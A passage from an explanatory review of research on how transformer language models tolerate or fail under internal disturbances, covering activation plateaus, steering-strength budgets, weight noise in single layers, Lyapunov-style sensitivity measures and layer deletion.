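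But the effect is small. An exponent of 2.42 means an equal mixture breaks the plateau at about 21 degrees instead of 20. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent is probably higher, because their directions only approximate the model's real features. They support this with a toy network whose features are known. Its exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true features, and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. But the toy network is built to suppress weak signals, since it applies tanh³, which turns an input of 0.1 into about 0.001. The experiment therefore shows that the method can detect such suppression, but it doesn't show that language models work the same way.

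An exponent above 2 isn't enough to identify a feature either. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with high exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. The exponent is also a poor measure of how flat the plateau is. Because the threshold is half of a maximum response, even a curve that rises in a straight line from the start has a plateau-breaking angle.

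### Error-correcting basins

We can't infer how the surrounding space is organised from a plateau around one activation. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, rotated activations through a full circle and passed every point on it through one or more layers. They then measured the speed, which is how far the output moves for a small change in angle. A basin is a region of low speed, where nearby points stay closer together than in the surrounding regions.

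Real activations lay in basins, or regions of low speed, with peaks in speed at about 90 degrees on either side. On a circle through two real activations, a barrier of high speed separated them. Finlayson and colleagues repeated this with artificial activations that had the same average and the same pattern of variation as real ones. These also lay in a low-speed region, but pairs of them generally shared one basin with no barrier. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.94 to 0.98 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B.

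Finlayson and colleagues found similar structure in newer models. This is useful evidence because their team is largely separate from the one behind the plateau studies, most of which share an author, Heimersheim. In some tests, they removed all the context except the marker at the start of the text, and the basins remained. This suggests that later layers can correct a disturbed token without copying information from the surrounding text.

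Finlayson and colleagues' evidence for correction is more indirect. Real activations usually grow longer from layer to layer, while artificial ones often shrink at first. After several layers, the artificial ones grew at nearly the normal rate, which they interpret as movement towards the regions where real activations lie. They may be right, but an artificial activation doesn't come from any text, so there is no correct state for the layers to restore. Speed in a basin is also low only relative to speed outside it, so points in the basin may still move apart. If they do, the basin doesn't attract them in the strict sense.

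### What happens beyond the edge

A flat region explains why a model tolerates small pushes. Because the region has a sharp edge, a slightly larger push could suddenly change the output, but the new output wouldn't necessarily be unusable. If the push moves the activation into the region of another real activation, the model should produce output that would be normal for a different text.

Several results support this. In Janiak and colleagues' test, the preference for "quiet" over "a" switched at about the same point as the internal jump. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gave Gemma-2-9B the opening "The other day I met someone who" and rotated its activations 30 degrees towards a direction for poverty, which moved them by 52% of their length. The model continued with a grammatical passage about a man who couldn't afford food. Finlayson and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky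 is blue and moved only the first token of the answer into a basin associated with refusals. The model then refused, and the later tokens also ended up in the refusal basin.

In the last case, a single push at one layer turned the entire answer into a refusal. KL divergence might have risen just as sharply if the push had produced nonsense, so a KL curve alone is not enough to diagnose behavioural collapse.

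Finlayson and colleagues also used basins to improve steering from English to Chinese. They adjusted the steering strength for each token, rather than fixing it, so that each activation landed at the lowest-speed point of the neighbouring basin. On web text not used to tune the fixed strength, the share of predictions in Chinese characters rose from 74.8% to 77.9%, while the share in other scripts fell from 8.2% to 6.6%. The gain is modest, but it suggests that the basins help determine the output and that a push can fail by going too far or not far enough.

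These examples all involve pushes towards meaningful directions. A random push of more than 40 degrees may not lead to any natural region. Heimersheim and Mendel measured how much GPT-2's predictions changed, not whether it could still write fluent text. Most of the other plateau experiments also measured only a single prediction or a late layer. These measurements can't detect endless repetition, which develops over many tokens and is more likely after much stronger pushes.

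### Is it error correction?

After a small push, the stream at a late layer is nearly what it would have been without the push. In this respect, plateaus resemble error-correcting codes, which restore a message after some of it has changed. The skip connections carry the push forward, so it doesn't disappear by itself. Its effect may shrink partly because the stream grows. If a vector of length 10 receives a push of 3.5 and later grows to a length of 100, the push shrinks from 35% of the length to 3.5%, even if no layer responds to it. But this dilution would reduce pushes of all sizes by the same proportion, so it can't explain a flat region followed by a jump. Later layers must therefore respond differently to small and large pushes.

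It is still unclear whether later layers correct small pushes in order to suppress interference between features. In the discussion below Heimersheim and Mendel's post, one reader argued that their results would follow even without superposition, as long as the model works correctly and represents features as directions. Heimersheim agreed that superposition isn't required but thought the results still require some kind of error correction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention two alternative explanations. Plateaus could be a general robustness that models learn in training, or real activations could lie on a curved, lower-dimensional surface, with the layers returning points to it after small pushes.

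A simpler possibility is that plateaus are a side effect of prediction. When the next word could be "quiet" or "a", a model predicts better if it suppresses differences that don't affect the choice and magnifies those that do. This would also produce flat regions with sharp boundaries and explain why the boundaries sharpen with training. It doesn't obviously explain why mixtures of features need slightly larger pushes, so the exponent above 2 is the most specific evidence for the superposition theory.

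A more direct test would switch off the suppression of small pushes and check whether features start to interfere with one another on ordinary text. The freezing test in GPT-2 Large came closest of these experiments, but it froze the whole output of the feed-forward steps, so it could not separate error correction from everything else those steps do.

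## Pushing one layer harder until the output fails

Three studies from 2026 raised the strength of a disturbance at one depth until the model's output became unusable. One added noise to a layer's weights, and the other two pushed the residual stream in a fixed direction. Their results for late layers seem to conflict. The last layer tolerated much more noise than the first, but it was the most fragile layer under one kind of push.

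### Noise in the weights of one layer

People with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, make characteristic mistakes when naming pictures. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce these mistakes by damaging LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. Its language part has 40 layers, numbered 0 to 39, and each token's stream contains 5,120 numbers. The researchers damaged one layer at a time and left the image-processing part, the embedding table and the unembedding matrix intact.

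They added the noise to weights, not to activations. Each affected weight w became w × (1 + ε), where ε is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For example, if w is 0.5 and ε is −1.4, the new weight is −0.2. In each run, they picked between 10% and 100% of the 5,120 stream entries at random and changed the layer's weights for those entries.

The noise level σ ranged from 1.1 to 2.0, so even the weakest noise was typically about as large as the weight itself. About 18% of the affected weights change sign at σ = 1.1, and about 31% at σ = 2.0. The experiment therefore didn't test the small disturbances that later layers can absorb. A supplementary table instead describes the noise as a random amount added to each weight regardless of its size, which would disturb small weights relatively more than large ones. However, the main text explicitly gives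 the multiplicative formula.

Yang and colleagues tested every combination of 40 layers, ten proportions and ten noise levels, and ran each of the 4,000 combinations with 50 random seeds. They used the 158 pictures from a standard naming test that the undamaged model named correctly. A classifier that agreed with experts on 89% of responses sorted the answers into seven categories.

| Category | Meaning | Example for a picture of a butterfly |
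|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right word | butterfly |
| Semantic | Related meaning | moth |
| Formal | Similar sound | buttercup |
| Mixed | Related meaning and similar sound | dragonfly |
| Unrelated | A real word with neither | table |
| Neologism | Not a real word | flitterfly |
| No response | No name, such as an empty output or a description | – |

The damaged model called peas "corn", for example, and in different runs it called a tractor "Ideas" and "sassd". It rarely produced formal errors, but all the other error categories were common under some settings.

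### How early and late layers fail

Yang and colleagues measured severity as the noise level times the proportion of affected entries, so a noise level of 1.5 in half of the entries has a severity of 0.75. Averaged over all layers and seeds, accuracy was 96.5% at the lowest severity and 0.6% at the highest. It fell to 50% at a severity of 0.73, and neologisms became more common than correct answers at 1.21.

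They describe this decline as graded rather than abrupt. But averaging over 40 layers can hide sudden failures, so the results for individual layers are more informative. Averaged over all noise settings, accuracy was 20.2% with damage in layer 0 and 71.9% with damage in layer 39. As noise increased in layers 30 to 39, the model's correct answers were replaced first by semantic errors and then by neologisms. With noise in layers 0 to 9, the model quickly began to produce neologisms or no name at all, and at lower severity.

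The contrast isn't absolute. With the mildest noise in layer 0, the model could still give a nearly correct answer, such as "Pencil" for a pen. With noise in half of the entries in any one of layers 25 to 39, it kept answering correctly up to a noise level of about 1.6, after which accuracy fell rapidly. At the highest severity, the model also failed when late layers were disturbed. Accuracy averaged 0.6% across the 40 layers, so it could not have exceeded 24% for any single layer.

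The paper gives two incompatible accounts of the last stage. In one passage, missing answers dominate under the strongest noise, while in another they peak at intermediate severity and then decline as neologisms increase. The model can't name pictures in either case, so the accounts differ only on the form the collapse takes. Yang and colleagues also cite a study of five text-only models that found a similar effect of depth.

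### A budget for a single push

Noise in the weights disturbs a layer's output in many directions at once. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, used a simpler disturbance, a push along the direction of one neuron. Each neuron in a feed-forward step adds some multiple of a fixed vector v to the residual stream r. Liu added an extra amount t of this vector:

r(t) = r + t·v.

The coherence budget is B = ‖r‖/‖v‖, the dose at which the push is as long as the stream. For example, if the stream r has a length of 100 and v has a length of 2, the budget is 50. A researcher can calculate the budget before trying any push, using the weights to find the length of v and one run on ordinary text to measure the length of r.

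The vector v is usually almost at right angles to the stream, so a push of one budget turns the stream by about 45 degrees. The collapse multiple is m* = t*/B, where t* is the dose at which the output collapses. If the output in the example collapses at a dose of 75, m* is 1.5 and the stream has turned by about 56 degrees.

Liu counted the output as collapsed when the share of distinct bigrams (word pairs) fell below 0.30. For Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words, Liu used the share of distinct characters instead. The bigram rule misses text that stays varied but drifts off task, which Liu saw in Qwen models after large pushes.

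A model can behave in a new but orderly way before it collapses. In Llama-3.1-8B, Liu found a neuron in layer 19 that, when pushed, made the model multiply instead of add, so it answered "3+4=" with 12. The model answered normally until the push reached about 0.3 budgets, then began giving coherent answers to the wrong problem, and its output started to collapse at about 1.1 budgets.

### Where the budget predicts poorly

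Liu tested the budget on neurons with no known function by pushing along 24 random neurons in each of six models, and later tested two more models, Mistral and Phi. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation in collapse dose between neurons of the same model was explained by the budget.

| Model | Mean m* | Turn at collapse | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.79 | 61° | 0.74 |
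| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.65 | 59° | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.62 | 58° | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.46 | 56° | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.43 | 55° | 0.48 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.38 | 54° | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.37 | 54° | 0.76 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.31 | 17° | 0.97 |

The initial prediction was that collapse would occur at exactly one budget. In seven models it took about 1.4 to 1.8 budgets, so the budget gives the rough scale of the collapse dose but not its exact value. The dose also varied between neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation was 29% of the mean, so collapse took about 1.0 to 1.9 budgets for a typical neuron. A regression that pooled neurons from different models explained 98% of the variation, but Liu discards this figure because Gemma's much larger budgets dominate it.

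After Liu divided each model's doses by its own m*, the damage curves of the first six models dropped at the same point. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the division sets each model's average collapse dose to 1. The steepness of the drop is more informative, because it suggests that the output stays varied until the push is close to the collapse dose, rather than getting steadily more repetitive.

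Liu attributes Gemma's fragility to its stream having nearly all of its length in one dimension. If one entry of the stream is 100 and the other entries together have a length of 20, the whole stream has a length of 102. A push of 30 is then 0.29 budgets, but it is 1.5 times as long as the other entries combined. If the model relies mostly on those entries, the push would overwhelm them. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from Gemma. Across all eight models, the link between m* and how evenly the stream's length is spread was not statistically significant, and Phi had a high m* despite a fairly concentrated stream.

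Gemma's low multiple also applies only to a push added directly to the stream. When Liu instead set single neurons in Gemma to extreme values, the stream never turned far enough to make the model collapse, because Gemma normalises the output of the feed-forward step before adding it to the stream.

Predictions were worst in the last few layers. In a separate test on 15 neurons associated with refusals, Liu predicted the collapse point of nearly all of them before pushing. Liu expected a neuron in layer 34 of Qwen3-4B to collapse at about 1.1 budgets, but it collapsed at 0.28. Another, in layer 32 of Qwen2.5-3B, was expected to collapse at 1.25 but did so at 0.52. Both models have 36 layers. For neurons in the first 80% of the layers, the average error was about half that of the whole set.

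### Switching the output language

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, pushed the stream from one language towards another in Qwen 3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16. For each layer, Srivastav found a direction d that separates sentences in the two languages and measured the average gap Δ between them along it. The push was

h′ = h + α·Δ·d,

where h is the stream and α is the strength. A strength of 1 moves the stream by the average gap between the languages. Strengths ran from 0 to 30, and Srivastav measured both the share of text in the target language and the rate of repeated word sequences.

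Without a push, Qwen's answers to English prompts contained no Chinese, and 89% of the characters in its answers to Chinese prompts were Chinese. The table lists four settings that switched the language of the answers with little repetition.

| Switch | Layer | Strength | Chinese characters | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 17 | 3.0 | 94.9% | 0.043 |
| English to Chinese | 24 (the last) | 0.5 | 98.1% | 0.036 |
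| Chinese to English | 18 | 2.0 | 0.3% | 0.124 |
| Chinese to English | 20 | 2.0 | 0.0% | 0.126 |

For the switch to Chinese, Srivastav recommends moderate strengths in layers 17 to 23, where the push is about 10% to 40% of the stream's length. This is well below the budgets of 1.4 to 1.8 at which most of Liu's models collapsed. The push's direction also matters. At layer 18 and a strength of 5, the push towards Chinese produced 99.4% Chinese characters, while a random push of the same length produced 2.7%.

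Strong pushes at the last layer of either model caused repetitive loops. Srivastav calls the final layers "universal" traps, which is a broad claim to base on two small models. Qwen's last layer produced coherent Chinese at a strength of 0.5, so it has a usable range, though a much narrower one than the layers just before it. In Llama's late layers, even random pushes partly changed the language, so some of that model's fragility doesn't depend on the language direction.

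### Why the last layer gets stuck in loops

After the last layer, only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix remain. A fixed push there favours the same tokens at every position, whatever the text is about. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analyse a simplified model in which the pushed vector goes straight to the unembedding matrix. They prove that as the push gets stronger, the probability of most tokens rises and then falls, and only the tokens it favours most keep gaining probability.

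Suppose a model chooses among an English word, an ordinary Chinese word and the Chinese word whose logit the push raises most. In this invented example, their logits start at 4, 2 and 0, and each unit of push strength adds 0, 2 and 3 respectively.

| Strength | English word | Ordinary Chinese word | Most favoured Chinese word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 6% | 47% | 47% |
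| 5 | 0% | 5% | 95% |

At a strength of 2, the context can still determine which Chinese word comes next. At 5, the same word scores highest almost regardless of the context, and the model repeats it. In a real model, the final normalisation limits how large the logits become, but a strong enough push still makes the stream point in nearly the same direction at every position. This explanation fits Liu's observations that pushes along late neurons tended to cause repetition, while pushes along early ones tended to produce scrambled text.

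A push at an earlier layer passes through more layers, which can combine it with the context or offset it. Another of Srivastav's experiments supports this. Removing the language component from Qwen's stream at early or middle layers left the share of Chinese characters at 89%, but removing it at layer 24 lowered the share to 17.6%. Later layers may have restored the missing component, or the model may not rely on that direction at earlier layers.

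### Comparing the three damage curves

| | Yang and colleagues | Liu | Srivastav |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | Random noise in one layer's weights | Fixed push along one neuron's vector | Fixed push from one language towards another |
| Strength relative to | Size of each weight | Length of the stream | Gap between the languages at that layer |
| Sign of failure | Wrong or missing name | Under 30% distinct word pairs | Repeated word sequences |
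| Shape of the curve | Gradual on average, faster in early layers | Steep drop, at 1.4 to 1.8 budgets in most models | Usable range, then loops, soonest in the last layer |

The type of disturbance probably explains much of the conflicting results for late layers. Noise in the weights of layer 39 changes only what layer 39 adds. The skip connections still carry everything the previous 39 layers contributed, which may be enough to name the picture. A push at the last layer moves the whole residual stream, and no later layer can respond to it.

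Noise in layer 0 does more damage because every later layer computes from the result. The residual stream also usually has a smaller norm in early layers, so each addition makes up a larger share of it.

Layers are harder to compare because the gap between English and Chinese can vary with depth, so the same α may be a much larger push at layer 24 than at layer 17. This difference in scaling is probably not the whole explanation, because Liu measured pushes relative to the stream and still found neurons near the end that caused collapse at relatively small pushes. But those were a few neurons selected for their link to refusals, and among the random neurons, m* declined only weakly with depth.

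The same problem affects comparisons between models. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Mistral 7B had the narrowest stable range of the models tested and failed at a strength of −6, but it had the highest m* in Liu's experiment. These results may be compatible, because a strength of 6 can be a much larger share of one model's stream than of another's.

Other steering experiments suggest that layers before the last one can be fragile too. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) tested the same strengths at three of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers. Layers 20 and 22 gave usable results, but at layer 24 the output was degenerate at most strengths. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method for making Llama-3.3-70B more compassionate severely damaged coherence at high strengths beyond layer 30 of 80.

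The task and the failure criterion also differ. Naming a picture takes one word, so the test can't detect a loop that would develop in a longer answer. Repetition rates don't measure whether a statement is true. Srivastav gave Qwen a Chinese sentence about Bob Dylan's 2016 Nobel Prize, and the unmodified model correctly said he had won it. After a push towards English at layer 18, one of the settings with little repetition, the model wrote fluently that he had never received the prize. This would count as an error under Yang and colleagues' criterion, but it counts as a successful switch under Srivastav's measures.

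## Whether small disturbances grow from layer to layer

A model can fail under a strong disturbance without being erratic. In the theory of dynamical systems, which studies states that change step by step according to a rule, erratic behaviour is called sensitive dependence. This means that two states that start almost equal move apart exponentially, so a tiny difference soon becomes large. Unlike Rahman's turbulence measure, a test for sensitive dependence needs two runs, one normal and one slightly disturbed.

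The finite-time Lyapunov exponent gives the average rate of separation. If the two runs differ by δ₀ at one layer and by δ_K after K more layers, the exponent is

Λ_K = (1/K) · ln(‖δ_K‖ / ‖δ₀‖).

The exponent is positive if the difference has grown and negative if it has shrunk. For example, a disturbance that grows by 10% a layer is about 21 times as large after 32 layers, and its exponent is ln(1.1), or 0.095. But if the residual stream grows by 5% a layer, it becomes 4.8 times as long over those layers, so the disturbance grows only about 4.4 times relative to the stream, with an exponent of 0.047. Relative growth usually matters more, because each layer normalises the stream before using it.

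The exponent also does not show where the growth occurs. A disturbance that grows 21-fold in the first layer and then stays the same size has the same exponent over 32 layers as one that grows by 10% at every layer.

### Damping in shallow layers and growth in deeper ones

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) adapted the Lyapunov exponent to language models in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*. They call their version a quasi-Lyapunov exponent because a model has a limited number of layers and each layer computes a different function. Their formula compares a disturbance at one layer with its effect at any later layer, but in their experiment they measured the effect only at the next layer.

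Li and colleagues ran a 40-layer model, which they call Qwen2-14B, on the prompt "Cats are animals". At layers 10, 20, 30 and 39, they changed one of the 5,120 entries in one token's vector, either by 0.01 or by 1% of its value. They labelled each entry of the next layer's output as divergent if it changed by more than the original entry had, and as convergent otherwise. The shallower layers showed mostly convergence, while the deeper ones showed pronounced divergence. The paper gives no average exponents, so the rate of growth is unknown.

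Counting entries can also mislead about a layer. If all 5,120 entries changed by a tenth of the size of the nudge, every one would count as convergent, yet the whole vector would have moved about seven times as far as the nudge, because many small changes add up.

The growth of the stream also complicates the comparison. Li and colleagues found that vectors grew by a factor of 1.32 per layer up to layer 9 and by 1.08 per layer from layer 10 to layer 38. At the first rate, the stream becomes 16 times as long over ten layers. If a disturbance grew by 10% per layer over the same ten layers, its size relative to the stream would fall to about a sixth of its starting value.

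In a second experiment, Li and colleagues set the smallest 5% of entries in every layer's output to zero. Accuracy on 11,528 Chinese multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. This drop is surprisingly large, because if the entries followed a normal distribution, the change at each layer would be less than 1% of the vector's length. They take the drop as confirmation that language models are chaotic. However, they disturbed the model again at every layer, so the damage could have built up even if no single disturbance grew.

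### What each part of a layer does

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, measured how much each part of a layer can enlarge a small disturbance. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and repeated the analysis on Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. For each part they computed the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the part's response to any tiny change in its input. The matrix's largest singular value is the stretch, the factor by which the part enlarges a disturbance in its most sensitive direction.

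The feed-forward step had a stretch above 1 at every layer. It also enlarged random disturbances on average, except in the first few layers, and enlarged them more towards the end of the model.

Attention also had a stretch above 1 at every layer. A disturbance can change both the values that attention mixes and the weights of the mixture. Jaca and colleagues argue that, apart from the effect of the fixed weight matrices, only the change in mixture weights can amplify a disturbance. This is true for each token, but they measured the stretch over the whole text, where a change in values can also be amplified. Suppose 100 tokens all attend only to the first token. A change of size 1 in that token's value then appears in all 100 outputs. Each output changes by 1, but the combined change, the square root of the sum of squares, is 10. The measured stretch grew roughly with the square root of the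 number of tokens, as it would in this example, so some of it may come from disturbances spreading to more tokens without growing in any of them.

Normalisation removes the part of a disturbance that points along the stream vector and divides the rest by the root mean square of the vector's entries. For the vector (3, 4), the root mean square is about 3.5, so a sideways push of 0.035 shrinks to 0.01. For the vector (0.3, 0.4), it is about 0.35, so the same push grows to 0.1. Jaca and colleagues conclude that normalisation counteracts growth, but it shrinks sideways pushes only where the root mean square is above 1.

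The skip connection carries a disturbance forward unchanged and adds the response of the attention or feed-forward step to it. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025), a theory of rounding errors, limits the growth of this sum: if the step multiplies a disturbance by at most ρ, the step and the skip connection together multiply it by at most 1 + ρ. The real growth can be much smaller. If a disturbance of 1 makes the step add −1, much like the cancelling layers that Patrawala and colleagues found, ρ is 1 and the limit is 2, but the two cancel and no disturbance remains.

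We therefore can't work out how a whole layer behaves from how much each of its parts stretches a disturbance. Jaca and colleagues also slightly changed one token's initial vector and followed the difference through complete layers. The difference grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly the same size in the middle layers and shrank in the last layers.

This looks like the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. The choice of layers may explain part of the conflict, because Li and colleagues tested none before layer 10. But they found growth near the end of the model, where Jaca and colleagues found shrinkage. The two teams used different models and measures, which may explain this difference, but neither tested that explanation.

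In the middle layers, the difference was almost exactly proportional to the initial push. Jaca and colleagues fitted a power of 0.993, where 1 would mean exact proportionality. This power describes how the difference depends on the size of the push, so it isn't a Lyapunov exponent, which would describe how the difference grows with depth.

### Growth in single layers and in the whole stack

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) reports Lyapunov exponents for two small models, Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-160M (12 layers). Farid measured the most sensitive direction of each layer and of the whole stack, on eight 16-token prompts, at several stages of training.

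| Measure | 70M, untrained | 70M, trained | 160M, untrained | 160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average exponent of single layers, relative to the stream | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole stack, per layer | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Alignment between layers | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

After training, a typical layer of either model enlarged a disturbance in its most sensitive direction about nine or ten times relative to the stream. The exponent of the whole stack rose much less, because the layers became sensitive to different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first entry of a vector and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a stretch of 2, but together they leave every disturbance unchanged. The alignment figure in the table is the logarithm of the whole stack's stretch divided by the sum of the logarithms of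 the single layers' stretches. It is 0 in this example, and it would be 1 if every layer stretched the same direction most.

Even the modest exponents for the whole stack correspond to growth of around 1,000 times in the most sensitive direction. But they include the growth of the stream, which Farid corrected for only in the single-layer exponents. The stream's growth can be estimated by dividing the whole stack's exponent by the alignment figure, which gives the uncorrected single-layer average, and then subtracting the corrected average. Once the stream's growth is removed from the whole stack's exponents, a disturbance in the most sensitive direction grows very roughly 2 to 10 times over the whole of either model.

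These measurements cover only two tiny models on short texts. Farid lists several things that nobody has measured, including how many directions expand across all the layers of a language model. It is also unknown whether models with more than a billion parameters show the same pattern, or whether low alignment makes a model more robust.

### When one changed token redirects an answer

Disturbances can also grow from one generated token to the next. Jaca and colleagues call a token's path through the layers vertical and the path from token to token horizontal. To study the horizontal path, they added a random disturbance with a length of 0.00025 to 0.0005 to the vectors of the prompt. The model always chose the most probable token, so its choices were not random.

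In about 90% of the pairs, the normal and the disturbed run began by producing identical tokens. The difference between their internal vectors stayed small and sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs separated rapidly. Exponential curves fitted this pattern poorly, so Jaca and colleagues could not estimate a reliable exponent and instead counted the tokens before the first difference.

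A jump of this kind could happen even in a model whose layers all shrink disturbances. If the top two tokens have logits of 5.00 and 4.99, a shift of 0.02 in the gap between them is enough to swap their order. The token that moves into first place then becomes part of the input for everything that follows, like an edit to the prompt.

Jaca and colleagues also limited attention to the most recent tokens and varied the limit. With very short limits, the runs diverged almost at once. With medium limits, they never diverged, apparently because the disturbed prompt passed beyond the limit while the answers were still identical. With long limits, they diverged later. This suggests that attention carries the disturbance from the prompt to later tokens, although a model trained with full attention may behave unusually when it can't attend to most of the text.

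A model can give a different answer without collapsing. Jaca and colleagues chose disturbances that kept the answers on topic, and a reasoning model can reach the same correct result through different steps.

Endless repetition is close to the opposite of sensitive dependence, because a loop makes the next tokens more predictable. Farid ran GPT-2 and Pythia-160M without any disturbance, always choosing the most probable token, and in each model 37 of 40 prompts ended in a loop. In GPT-2, the smallest gap in a cycle between the logits of the repeated token and its best competitor typically rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 3.63 in the twentieth, so small disturbances became less likely to break the loop as it continued. Because undisturbed models also loop, an experiment that counts loops as collapse needs an undisturbed run for comparison, at least with small models.

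### Whether "chaos" is the right word

Chaos theory usually describes a system that applies the same rule endlessly. The system's Lyapunov exponent is the limit of the average growth rate of a small disturbance as the number of steps goes to infinity. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that this limit doesn't exist for a transformer, which has finitely many layers, and uses only finite-time exponents.

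Because a model has a finite number of layers, the exponent depends on the units used to measure the vectors. If we measured the vectors at the last of 32 layers in units ten times smaller, the exponent would rise by ln(10)/32, or 0.072. That is close to the exponent of a disturbance that grows by 10% a layer, which is 0.095. Over a million steps, the choice of units would hardly matter. A small positive exponent across a stack of layers may therefore reflect the choice of scale more than any erratic behaviour.

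The theory fits better when a model applies the same layer repeatedly. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, trained such models, mainly on Sudoku puzzles. The most accurate ones had a largest exponent of about 0.1, which multiplies a disturbance by about five over the 16 repetitions used in training. Models designed to settle into a fixed state had negative exponents and lower accuracy. Some sensitivity is therefore compatible with good performance, at least in these models, which had no feed-forward steps and let every token attend to all the others.

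Generation also applies the same model repeatedly, so the word "chaotic" fits it better than it fits a single pass through the layers. Jaca and colleagues found further similarities between generation and chaotic systems, such as states that nearly recur and then separate. But without a reliable exponent, the evidence supports "sensitive" better than "chaotic". For a finite stack of different layers, it is clearer to report how much a disturbance of a given size grows between two named layers.

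### How growth can coexist with stable outputs

An exponent describes how tiny disturbances grow or shrink around one activation, and it can differ greatly between activations in the same model. In the invented rule from the discussion of activation plateaus, every layer moves a position t between two texts to 3t² − 2t³. Near t = 0, a small difference almost disappears in a single layer. At t = 0.5, it grows by half, which gives an exponent of 0.41. A model can thus be stable on a plateau and sensitive at its edge. Farid cites a 2023 study in which Storm and colleagues found this arrangement in simple classifiers, with narrow ridges of high exponents separating the classes.

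Most pushes also miss the sensitive directions. If a layer stretches one of 4,096 directions 50-fold and leaves the others unchanged, a random push typically grows by only about 27%. An experiment with random pushes can therefore find much less growth than one that searches the same layer for its most sensitive direction.

Rounding erases some disturbances. Between 0.5 and 1, the 16-bit numbers that many models use are about 0.0005 apart, so adding 0.0002 to 0.75 gives 0.75 again. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, found that small disturbances in early layers either grew rapidly or vanished. They describe three ranges of disturbance size. Below a threshold that depends on the input, a disturbance vanishes and the output stays constant. Above it, rounding errors dominate and make the outputs diverge. For still larger disturbances, the real difference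 between the inputs outweighs the rounding errors.

The stable range in this account is much too small to explain activation plateaus, where pushes of more than a third of a vector's length can have little effect. But the middle range shows how a model can be sensitive to tiny errors and still produce stable text. Rounding errors may change the last digits of every logit, but the answer stays the same as long as the same token ranks first at each step.

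## Deleting, skipping and swapping layers

Deleting a layer disturbs a model far more crudely than the tiny changes used to measure growth rates, but most of the larger models in these experiments still predict text fairly well without one middle layer. They fail when they lose the first layer or too many of the others, and long reasoning often gets worse before short answers do.

### What each intervention tests

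Deleting a layer tests whether the rest of the model can work without that layer's addition. Skipping several layers in a row does the same on a larger scale, and engineers call it pruning when they do it permanently to shrink a model. Swapping two layers keeps both but gives them unfamiliar inputs, so it tests whether their order matters.

Suppose the stream is a single number, 10. Layer A always adds 2, and layer B adds half of whatever it receives. In the normal order, A gives 12 and B then gives 18. Swapping them gives 17, deleting A gives 15, and deleting B gives 12. If swapping layers harms a model less than deleting them, the layers still make useful additions when they run slightly out of order.

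### One layer at a time

In an early test, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other layer raised perplexity almost imperceptibly. Lad and colleagues extended the tests to 16 models from five families, including GPT-2, Pythia and Phi, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used a million tokens of varied text and recorded how often the disturbed model ranked the same next token first as the undisturbed model did.

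The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. This range can't include the first layer, because deleting or moving it was catastrophic. The models then spread their probability over many tokens instead of always predicting the same one, so their output would look more like random words than a loop. Lad and colleagues see the first layer as an extension of the embedding table. Without it, all later layers receive vectors unlike any they received in training.

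The last layer's importance varied more between models. Swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in Pythia models, while GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 is sturdier partly because its training randomly switched off parts of the network, and partly because each of its layers has fewer parameters. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them.

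*Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports similar tolerance in LLaMA-2-7B. For 21 of the 31 layers tested, removing that layer alone raised perplexity by less than 0.5. The increase tended to be smaller for layers that changed the size of errors little relative to the stream, but the correlation was only 0.46, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation.

SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller model with 30 layers, is a counterexample. Deleting layer 11 made its perplexity about 635 times as high, according to *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026). Deleting layer 10 made it about 100 times as high, while deleting layer 17 slightly lowered it. Losing one middle layer can therefore cause behavioural collapse, at least in this model. The test shows that the later layers can't work without the output of layer 11, which the paper calls the "model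 brain", but it doesn't show what layer 11 computes.

### Four proposed stages of inference

Lad and colleagues suggest that layers at different depths do different kinds of work.

| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
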